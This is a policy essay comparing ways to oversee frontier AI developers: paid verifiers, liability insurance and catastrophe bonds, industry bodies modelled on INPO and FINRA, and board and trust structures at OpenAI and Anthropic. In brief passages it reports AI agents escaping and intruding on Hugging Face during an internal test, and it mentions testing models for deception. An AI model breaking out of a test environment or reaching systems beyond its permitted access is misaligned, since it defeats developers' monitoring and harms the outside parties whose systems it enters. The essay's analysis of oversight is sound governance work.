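Catastrophes are also a poor test of verifiers because they are rare. Imagine a lax verifier whose three clients each have a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, ten times the level that a careful verifier would accept. The chance that no client has a catastrophe in ten years is still 74% for the lax verifier, compared with 97% for the careful one. The under secretary could seldom tell them apart in time from outcomes alone, and would have to find lax work by repeating assessments, which the bill allows but doesn't require on any schedule.

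A disputed assessment would also be hard to settle, because the bill treats protection as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that wants to please a client can assume large benefits, and nobody can easily prove the estimate wrong. Victims could not put much pressure on verifiers either, because the July text makes verifiers immune from suits over catastrophes except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Few organisations would accept the work without immunity if one mistake could bring a billion-dollar claim. But Coffee thinks auditors became more compliant before Enron because their legal risk had declined, and the immunity removes that risk for verifiers.

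A regulator can easily revoke a verifier's licence only if another verifier can take over. With only two or three qualified bodies, the government might hesitate to revoke a licence, as prosecutors apparently hesitated with KPMG. The bill would partly address this by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of verifiers and their independence.

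Congress could follow the Gujarat model more closely by changing who pays and assigns the verifiers. The July text already charges large developers a fee to fund a public register, and a similar levy could pay the verifiers. The under secretary could then assign them to developers at random for fixed terms. Some verifiers would be sent to companies whose technology they know less well, and developers would have to show their secrets to a body they had not chosen. Those drawbacks seem acceptable if the alternative is a certificate that nobody has reason to believe.

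### Compulsory insurance as an alternative

AI Frontiers proposes having insurers check AI developers. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and the insurer would pay from its own capital if their models harmed others. Because overlooking a danger could lose it money, the insurer would want to inspect a developer before setting a price, and it could charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it.

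Insurers have played this role before. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, begins with the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin helped to found in 1752. The insurer encouraged building in brick and spread methods of preventing fires. (Dattani and Kvist founded a company that insures AI agents, so they have a financial interest in the idea.) The Institute for Law & AI explains that insurers can lower their prices and win business when their customers are safer, and that every accident they prevent after selling a policy saves them money. Car insurers pay for safety training and install devices that record how people drive.

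The scheme works only if developers are liable, because a company that courts will never order to pay damages has no liability to insure. Compulsory insurance therefore conflicts with Ball's shield and fits better with the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders.

An insurer can judge badly even with its own capital at stake. Before 2008 the insurance group AIG, through a subsidiary, sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, many with the same triple-A ratings that later collapsed. AIG misjudged these securities even though it stood to lose everything if they failed, and the US government committed about $180 billion to rescue it. The contracts were derivatives that escaped insurance regulation, whereas ordinary insurers face stricter rules about how much capital they hold. Still, the employees who sold the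 protection earned bonuses years before the losses arrived, much as an audit partner profits before a fraud comes to light.

### What insurers can and cannot price

An insurer sets a price by estimating how often a loss will happen and how large it will be, which it can do well when losses are frequent, limited in size and mostly independent of one another. Some AI harms could become losses of this kind. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, sued Google for $110 million over false search results that the installer says cost it $24 million in sales. After enough such cases, insurers would know roughly what a chatbot's false statement costs.

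Many insurers are pulling back in the meantime. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for official permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and agents, and Mosaic called the technology too much of a "black box". Some specialised cover exists. Google has arranged policies with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re that explicitly include AI, though Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* describes such deals as exceptions.

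*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the problem mainly to missing information. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the controls they describe exist. As a result, the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy, and customers may take less care once insured. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still never developed a way to verify customers' security, so insurers charge for the risk without doing much to reduce it.

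Insurers also risk bankruptcy when many of their customers use the same AI model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the expected yearly cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. An insurer with $200 million would then go bankrupt and leave most of the losses unpaid. Because it can't lose more than $200 million, it also has too little reason to prevent losses beyond that amount.

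The largest AI catastrophes would be rarer and larger still, and there are no past cases from which to estimate their risk. Trout (2024) therefore wants the government to insure against them. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join a programme and pay fees based on the risk they create, so officials could reward safer conduct directly. The fee would be a better incentive than a free government guarantee, but officials would have to estimate the same unfamiliar risks as insurers, and developers would lobby them over the estimates. Trout accepts that no such scheme can cover threats to human survival, because the government could not pay for those either.

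Investors could carry some of the risk instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the investors lose their money and it goes towards the damage. Because the money is set aside from the start, victims can be compensated up to that sum even if the developer goes bankrupt. Investors who thought a developer had become careless would demand more interest, which would give the public a price for that developer's risk. To judge this, investors would need to know what was happening inside the company, so they would need access to reports like those the FRONTIER Act would require.

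If insurance were compulsory, AI developers would still need auditors, but the insurer would choose and pay them. An insurer wants to learn about dangers before it sells a policy, whereas a developer wants a certificate. This advantage depends on the insurer staying independent of its customers. If the frontier developers jointly owned the insurer as a mutual, it would be another body run by the companies it was supposed to check.

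## Industry bodies that police their own members

An insurer owned by the frontier developers would be one kind of industry body. Competitors have set up many others, which write common rules and sometimes inspect their members and punish those that break the rules. Competitors have a reason to set up such bodies if customers, insurers and legislators blame the whole industry for one company's accident.

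### How one company's accident hurts its rivals

People who live near a chemical plant cannot inspect its valves. If a similar plant elsewhere explodes, they may reasonably conclude that theirs is more dangerous than they thought, even if another company runs it more carefully. Companies in the same industry therefore share a reputation, which the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called a "reputation commons" in 2002. As with a fishery that many boats use, any one user can damage it for all the others. Companies share a reputation only to the extent that outsiders cannot judge each one separately.

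Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how accidents at one US chemical company affected the share prices of others. They tracked 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had injured or killed someone. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. In the five years after it, the loss was about 1.1%. Over the whole period, companies lost an average of about 1% after an accident of their own, roughly the same as they lost after a rival's accident in the five years following Bhopal.

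AI developers show signs of the same dependence. In June 2026 the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the government, hoping to avoid the same treatment, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs for similar break-ins, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026).

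A bad shared reputation can also outlast the conduct that caused it. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, models a group in which outsiders see only part of each member's record, so they also judge each member by the group's past behavior. Suppose customers learn of a company's past lapse half the time. If 10% of companies have lapsed, there is a 95% chance that a company with no known lapse is clean. If 80% have lapsed, the chance is only 33%. A company that has never lapsed then earns little trust for its clean record and has little reason to maintain it.

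In the working-paper version, Tirole (1993) shows that a single bad period can leave a group with a bad reputation permanently. Outsiders distrust even newcomers with spotless records because of what earlier members did, so the newcomers see no benefit in honesty and behave dishonestly too, which confirms the suspicion. A short crackdown does not restore trust, because outsiders need to see several clean periods first. Tirole offers this as an example, not a general law, but it gives an industry a strong reason to prevent the first scandal.

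### Why each company would rather leave the work to others

Suppose six developers can each adopt a safety measure for $30 million, and each adoption spares each of the six an expected $10 million in lost trust. If all six adopt it, each spends $30 million and gains $60 million. But a company that doesn't adopt it while the other five do gains $50 million and spends nothing, which leaves it $20 million better off than if it had joined them. Every company has the same incentive not to adopt the measure, and if none of them does, none gains anything.

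An industry body could remove the temptation to skip the measure by imposing a penalty of more than $20 million. If it caught only one skipped measure in three, the penalty would have to exceed $60 million. Few industry bodies can impose penalties anywhere near that large. Barnett and King note that in many industries antitrust law forbids industry bodies from controlling and punishing their members, since competitors who can jointly punish a company can also use that power to keep prices up.

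A careful company may prefer to set itself apart from its industry rather than try to improve the whole industry. Joining an industry body with strict rules can help, but only if poor performers find the rules too expensive to follow, someone credible checks compliance, and customers can reward members.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

The US chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, began Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the Bhopal disaster. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, writes that the companies hoped to improve the industry's reputation by voluntarily addressing environmental and safety concerns. The association made participation a condition of membership, and companies had to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies.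 They gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. But no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and for years the association did not expel anyone for ignoring them.

King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). US law requires plants to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, so the researchers had data on both members and non-members. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared the emissions of more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996 with the emissions expected for each plant's size and industry. The companies that joined had been dirtier than their peers. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

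In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger followed plants from 1988 to 2001 and reached a harsher conclusion. Their statistical method was meant to separate the effect of joining the programme from the fact that dirtier companies were more likely to join. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals about four years of that decline. Companies may have relied on the programme's good name instead of making their plants cleaner.

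The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, also from 2013, they estimated that Responsible Care made accidents at members' plants about 69% less likely. An explosion destroys the company's equipment, injures its staff and appears in the news, whereas neighbours can rarely tell when a chimney releases slightly more of a toxic gas. Members seem to have improved where much of the harm from a failure fell on them and outsiders could see the failure, as expected from the condition for honesty.

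Barnett and King found that Responsible Care also worked as reputation management. After 1989 an average accident no longer had a noticeable effect on other companies' share prices. The improvement came from accidents at member companies, and it benefited rivals outside the programme as much as those inside. Barnett and King think openness explains this, because people who had toured a plant and knew its risks found less to alarm them in an accident. The time since Bhopal did not explain the pattern, though other changes in the 1990s might have contributed. The programme's success is a problem for oversight by reputation, because it weakened one of the pressures that had led companies to create the programme. Investors stopped marking down the whole industry even though members polluted no less than other companies.

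From 2005 the association required outside certification. Auditors now visit a member's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and companies publish some results. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business page on King's work, cites a federal report that credits the research with helping the programme fulfil its promise. With certification, a company could no longer simply declare that it followed the codes. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, who certifies that it has a proper management system, not that its emissions are low. Both pollution studies end before certification began, so they cannot show whether it made plants cleaner.

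### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

US nuclear operators founded a much stronger body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March. Every company running a nuclear plant joined. A second serious accident anywhere could have closed the whole industry, so INPO's founding chairman described each operator as "a hostage of each other licensee". Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, from that remark.

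INPO's influence over a plant comes from several connected practices:

- Every 18 to 24 months, a team of its own staff and experienced people from other operators spends about two weeks at the plant. They watch the crews at work as well as reading the records.
- INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grade from the public but reveals it to the other operators' chief executives at a yearly meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face people who could suffer from its next mistake.
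- The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, has inspectors of its own and can fine an operator or shut its plant.

The worry that a jointly owned insurer would go easy on its owners doesn't apply to this insurer, because its members pay one another's claims. If it undercharges a careless operator, the careful operators cover the difference. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator in the country must also contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers. The maximum contribution is now more than $100 million per reactor.

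### Peach Bottom

Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the management of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years, but INPO could not on its own get the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, to do much about it. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

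After failing to persuade the managers, INPO told the company's board in January 1988 that senior management was the problem and that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry. The chief executive and the president left within months. The NRC later fined the company $1.25 million and allowed the plant to restart in 1989.

Rees reads the episode as evidence that INPO's power depended on the regulator. The company could ignore its peers' criticism while the plant was running and earning money, but not once it needed the NRC's permission to reopen. INPO helped too, because it had a detailed record of what was wrong and could speak to the board on behalf of fellow operators who wanted the plant to succeed. The public did not learn about the plant's problems from INPO.

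The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its findings confidential so that staff will speak frankly to its inspectors. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had requested them. Because customers, neighbours and journalists cannot see the reports, this arrangement works only if the people who do see them act on what they read.

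US reactors became more reliable. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. The NRC also tightened its rules in those years and operators gained experience, so the improvement was not all due to INPO. INPO's peer inspectors and the NRC both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel.

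### What nuclear operators had that chemical companies lacked

The table compares the two programmes with the body that three AI developers were planning in September 2026.

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Planned AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | A minority of chemical companies | Every US nuclear operator | Three founders, other members undecided |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak | Very strong |
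| Who checks members | Each company itself | Visiting peers and INPO staff | Outside testers and certified auditors |
| Cost of failing | Almost none | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, attention from the NRC | Not announced |
| Regulator behind the body | None enforcing the codes | The NRC, which can close a plant | None planned |

Membership matters because a company outside an industry body can still ruin the reputation of its members. On average, only about 17% of the companies in Barnett and King's sample belonged to the chemical association. King concludes, on the Tuck School page, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and need clear, impartial checks on compliance. INPO had both outside pressure and such checks from early on.

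INPO's members also faced little competition from one another, an advantage that is easier to overlook. When INPO began, most US electricity companies had a local monopoly, so an operator in Georgia lost no customers by teaching one in Ohio how to run a reactor safely. In 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that the oil industry create a similar body, but warned that oil companies compete and guard their technology in ways that nuclear operators did not. AI developers do too, and an inspector visiting from a rival would see the training methods and unreleased models that determine who is ahead.

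There are few AI developers, so it is easier for an industry body to notice who is missing or has fallen behind. The body could also avoid some of the secrecy problem by employing permanent inspectors instead of borrowing them from rival developers, but those inspectors would need the technical knowledge that peers bring.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, lists the Forum's purposes as advancing safety research, developing tests and benchmarks, and building a public library of good practice. Anthropic (2023) added in its copy of the announcement that other frontier developers could join if they were willing to collaborate on safety. In 2025 the members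 agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

This work is useful because when one developer finds a way around a safeguard, its rivals can test for the same weakness before criminals do. But under its launch statement, the Forum has no inspectors, grades or penalties. It spreads good practice as INPO does, but lacks INPO's means of confronting a bad operator. A member that broke its own safety framework might embarrass the others, but they have announced no procedure for responding.

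### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body with more authority. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US stockbrokers. FINRA is private and funded by the industry, but nearly every brokerage that deals with the public has to belong to it. It can fine a firm or bar it from the business, and the SEC, the federal markets regulator, oversees it.

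The AI version would work in stages:

1. The body sets benchmarks that decide which models count as "frontier", and updates them as abilities improve. Models below the threshold are exempt.
2. Developers voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
3. Once the tests prove reliable, passing them becomes a condition of releasing a frontier model in the US market, wherever its developer is based.

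Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger seemed serious enough. Industry would provide most of the money, and Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority on the board.

The proposal drew wide support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and even David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly helping to develop a similar plan under the SEC. Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear path to mandatory ones and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

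FINRA has a mixed record. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some large brokerages found an occasional fine cheaper than proper compliance. SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigators, examined FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, while SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved it. Even a self-regulator with legal powers may therefore hesitate to use them against the companies that fund it, and a body without such powers would have even less leverage over them.

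### What the three developers are planning

By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were working on their own AI standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* first reported the talks, and OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three had wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without the government.

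The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language account of that report, lists the body's intended tasks: supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, spelling out how developers should fulfil their existing voluntary commitments, and certifying auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

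Several of these tasks would fill gaps. A shared definition of an incident would make it harder for a company to decide that its own agents' escape did not count as one, and a body that interpreted safety frameworks could have ruled on the disputes over xAI's and OpenAI's releases. Its rulings would matter only if companies had to obey them. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found that the body's enforcement powers had not been set out. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find.

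The founders hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch appears to have become public by early December. Five days after the report, the same three companies signed the White House pact, which does not require them to join any industry body.

The change from July to September removed the kind of regulatory consequences that back up INPO and FINRA. An operator that defied INPO had to answer to the NRC, and a brokerage that leaves FINRA generally loses the right to deal with the public. Under the plans reported so far, a developer that failed the new body's tests could resign and release its model anyway. It would risk public criticism and might lose customers who insisted on certification. The founders could strengthen the body by writing penalties into a contract before anyone knows which members will incur them. For example, each member could deposit money that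 it would forfeit if an independent panel found a serious breach.

### Antitrust and smaller rivals

An industry body that penalizes members or coordinates their decisions runs a legal risk, because competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking antitrust law. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging".

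AI companies may not need so much protection from antitrust law to work together on safety. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the demand for an exemption a ruse. Much depends on what the companies want to do together. Sharing information about a flaw helps customers and need not affect prices or release dates. An agreement not to release stronger models before a certain date restricts what customers can buy, even if safety is the sincere reason. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. It would cover sharing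 information about a flaw but not an agreement to delay releases.

Smaller developers worry instead that the leaders will write rules only the leaders can afford. If testing a model costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of yearly revenue for a company with $20 billion and 10% for one with $200 million. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier protects most start-ups and universities. But it ends when a small company becomes a serious competitor, and a body paid for by its largest rivals would then decide whether its model was safe to sell.

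Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, have particular reason to worry, because a standard that assumes the developer controls every copy would exclude them. Under the reported plans, the first round of assessments is not expected to cover Meta or many open-model developers unless their models reach the threshold. This makes exclusion less of a concern, but accidents at companies outside the body could still harm its founders. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

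Government oversight would help with both problems. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, which lets small brokerages appeal and makes it harder for large ones to disguise a cartel as a safety measure. An AI body under similar supervision could punish its members with less legal risk, and a rival it had rejected could ask an official to review the test.

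## Boards, trusts and safety committees inside the company

A company's own directors can ask to see an unreleased model, whereas an industry body can delay a member's product only if it knows about the product. Rivals or customers may also sue over a delay imposed by an industry body, but a developer that postpones its own launch without consulting its competitors breaks no antitrust law. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for the public's trust partly on the grounds that people inside each company have a duty to look beyond profit and the power to refuse. The board committees promised in the White House pact are based on the same idea.

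### What an internal overseer needs

Directors of an ordinary company can find it hard to put the public first. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner.

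OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form meant to avoid this. Their directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But directors have wide leeway in striking that balance, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over it. The form permits restraint without requiring much of it, so a great deal depends on who sits on the board or committee that could insist on it. Such a body needs four things:

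- **Information.** It has to learn about a danger while there is still time to act, including from staff who disagree with their managers.
- **Authority.** It needs a clear right to stop a release or a test, not just to give advice.
- **Independence.** Its members' pay and tenure should not depend on the executives they oversee or on the company's share price.
- **The ability to survive using its power.** After a refusal, the company must still function and the people who refused must still have their positions.

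OpenAI's board lacked the last of these in 2023.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, and left the nonprofit's board in control. The board's duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. OpenAI advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". By November 2023 the board had six members. Three were insiders: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who held no shares in the company.

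On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying without examples that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Toner said the following year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had misinformed it about the company's safety processes. If so, the board had been poorly informed long before it dismissed him.

The reaction came from Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, and from OpenAI's employees, most of whom had no vote either. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power. It offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy their shares at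 a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*), and only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The board's legal right to dismiss Altman was never in serious doubt. A law firm that reviewed the episode concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, and that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. But the board could not stop staff from leaving, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier, was ready to hire them. Toner reportedly argued that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission. Its staff, however, would then have continued the same work at Microsoft, whose directors had no comparable duty to humanity.

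The board's conduct was partly to blame. It appointed two interim chief executives in three days and never gave employees a reason they could weigh against their loyalty to Altman. A board that had prepared a successor and explained itself might have kept some of the staff, but it would still have been asking them to risk a large sum of money. Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

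### OpenAI's board after the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after former employees objected and the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened. Under the arrangement completed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors.

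The restructuring also gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee a power it can more easily use. Stokel-Walker describes a memorandum with California's attorney general that lets the committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. In 2023 the directors used their most drastic power and dismissed the chief executive. Employees are much less likely to resign over a month's delay to one product than over the loss of their leader, so the committee has a better chance of surviving if it blocks a release. OpenAI also made its promise to a state official, who may be able to hold the company to it.

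The committee's independence is less secure. Many foundation directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made two partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings without a vote.

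A right to halt releases would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion either, because it happened during an internal test. A committee can act only on what it knows about, and the employees who warned about poor monitoring before the intrusion took their concerns to executives.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main safeguard is a separate body that chooses most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of share that has no economic rights but lets them elect and remove directors.

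Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, two groups have together controlled its board. The trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs additional approval. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, which is enough to elect the other three. The ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9% (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

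Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no general vote. That removes one source of commercial pressure, though Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either. Several of Anthropic's shareholders also supply its chips or computing capacity. Their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has pressed Anthropic to change its conduct.

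The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the share prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence Anthropic mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

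The trust had four members in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). They were Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. The fifth seat had been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

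Cuéllar had been a trustee only since January. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his conduct. But trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, and that protection is weaker if they can move directly from the trust to a senior post at the company. A waiting period of a year or two would help.

The trust's expertise also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of its four members made a career in AI safety research, whereas OpenAI's foundation can draw on Christiano, who was one of the trust's first members. Experienced generalists may be better at standing up to a chief executive, but they depend more on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a test result is alarming.

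A right to choose a majority of the board is of little use if the seats stay empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that in early October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally broke ties.

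### Who can overrule the trust

For three years outsiders could not read the rules of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The lawyers who designed it explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of shareholders could act as a safeguard against the trustees, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. They called the trust "a kind of modest experiment". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that this safeguard also meant shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

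On 22 October 2026, a Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the terms of Anthropic's trust agreement as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the agreement with its *Form S-1* (2026), which US law requires before a public share sale. Securities law thus led Anthropic to disclose terms it had not published voluntarily.

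In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which is there to check their work. OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to leave, whereas a similar alliance at Anthropic could use a vote. The provision has some merit, because trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or reckless, and somebody has to be able to stop them. Many of Anthropic's employees also joined because of its stated concern for safety, and they might side with the trust. But the trust would probably be weakest in a dispute where founders and staff agreed that a release should go ahead.

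Outside investors can do little to defend the trust. They can sue to enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10% of the voting power of a defined group of shares for a year, and they must keep that stake until the case ends. At a valuation of more than $1 trillion, a 10% stake would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the trustees, the company and the founders have their own enforcement rights. Customers and the public have no comparable right.

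### Who can stop a release

Boards and trustees meet occasionally, while developers release models every few weeks. Executives and the safety groups that advise them therefore make most decisions.

| Developer | Who assesses the danger | Who decides | Who else can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | The chief executive or a person he designates | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
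| Anthropic | Staff, including its Frontier Red Team | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, and in some cases the trust |
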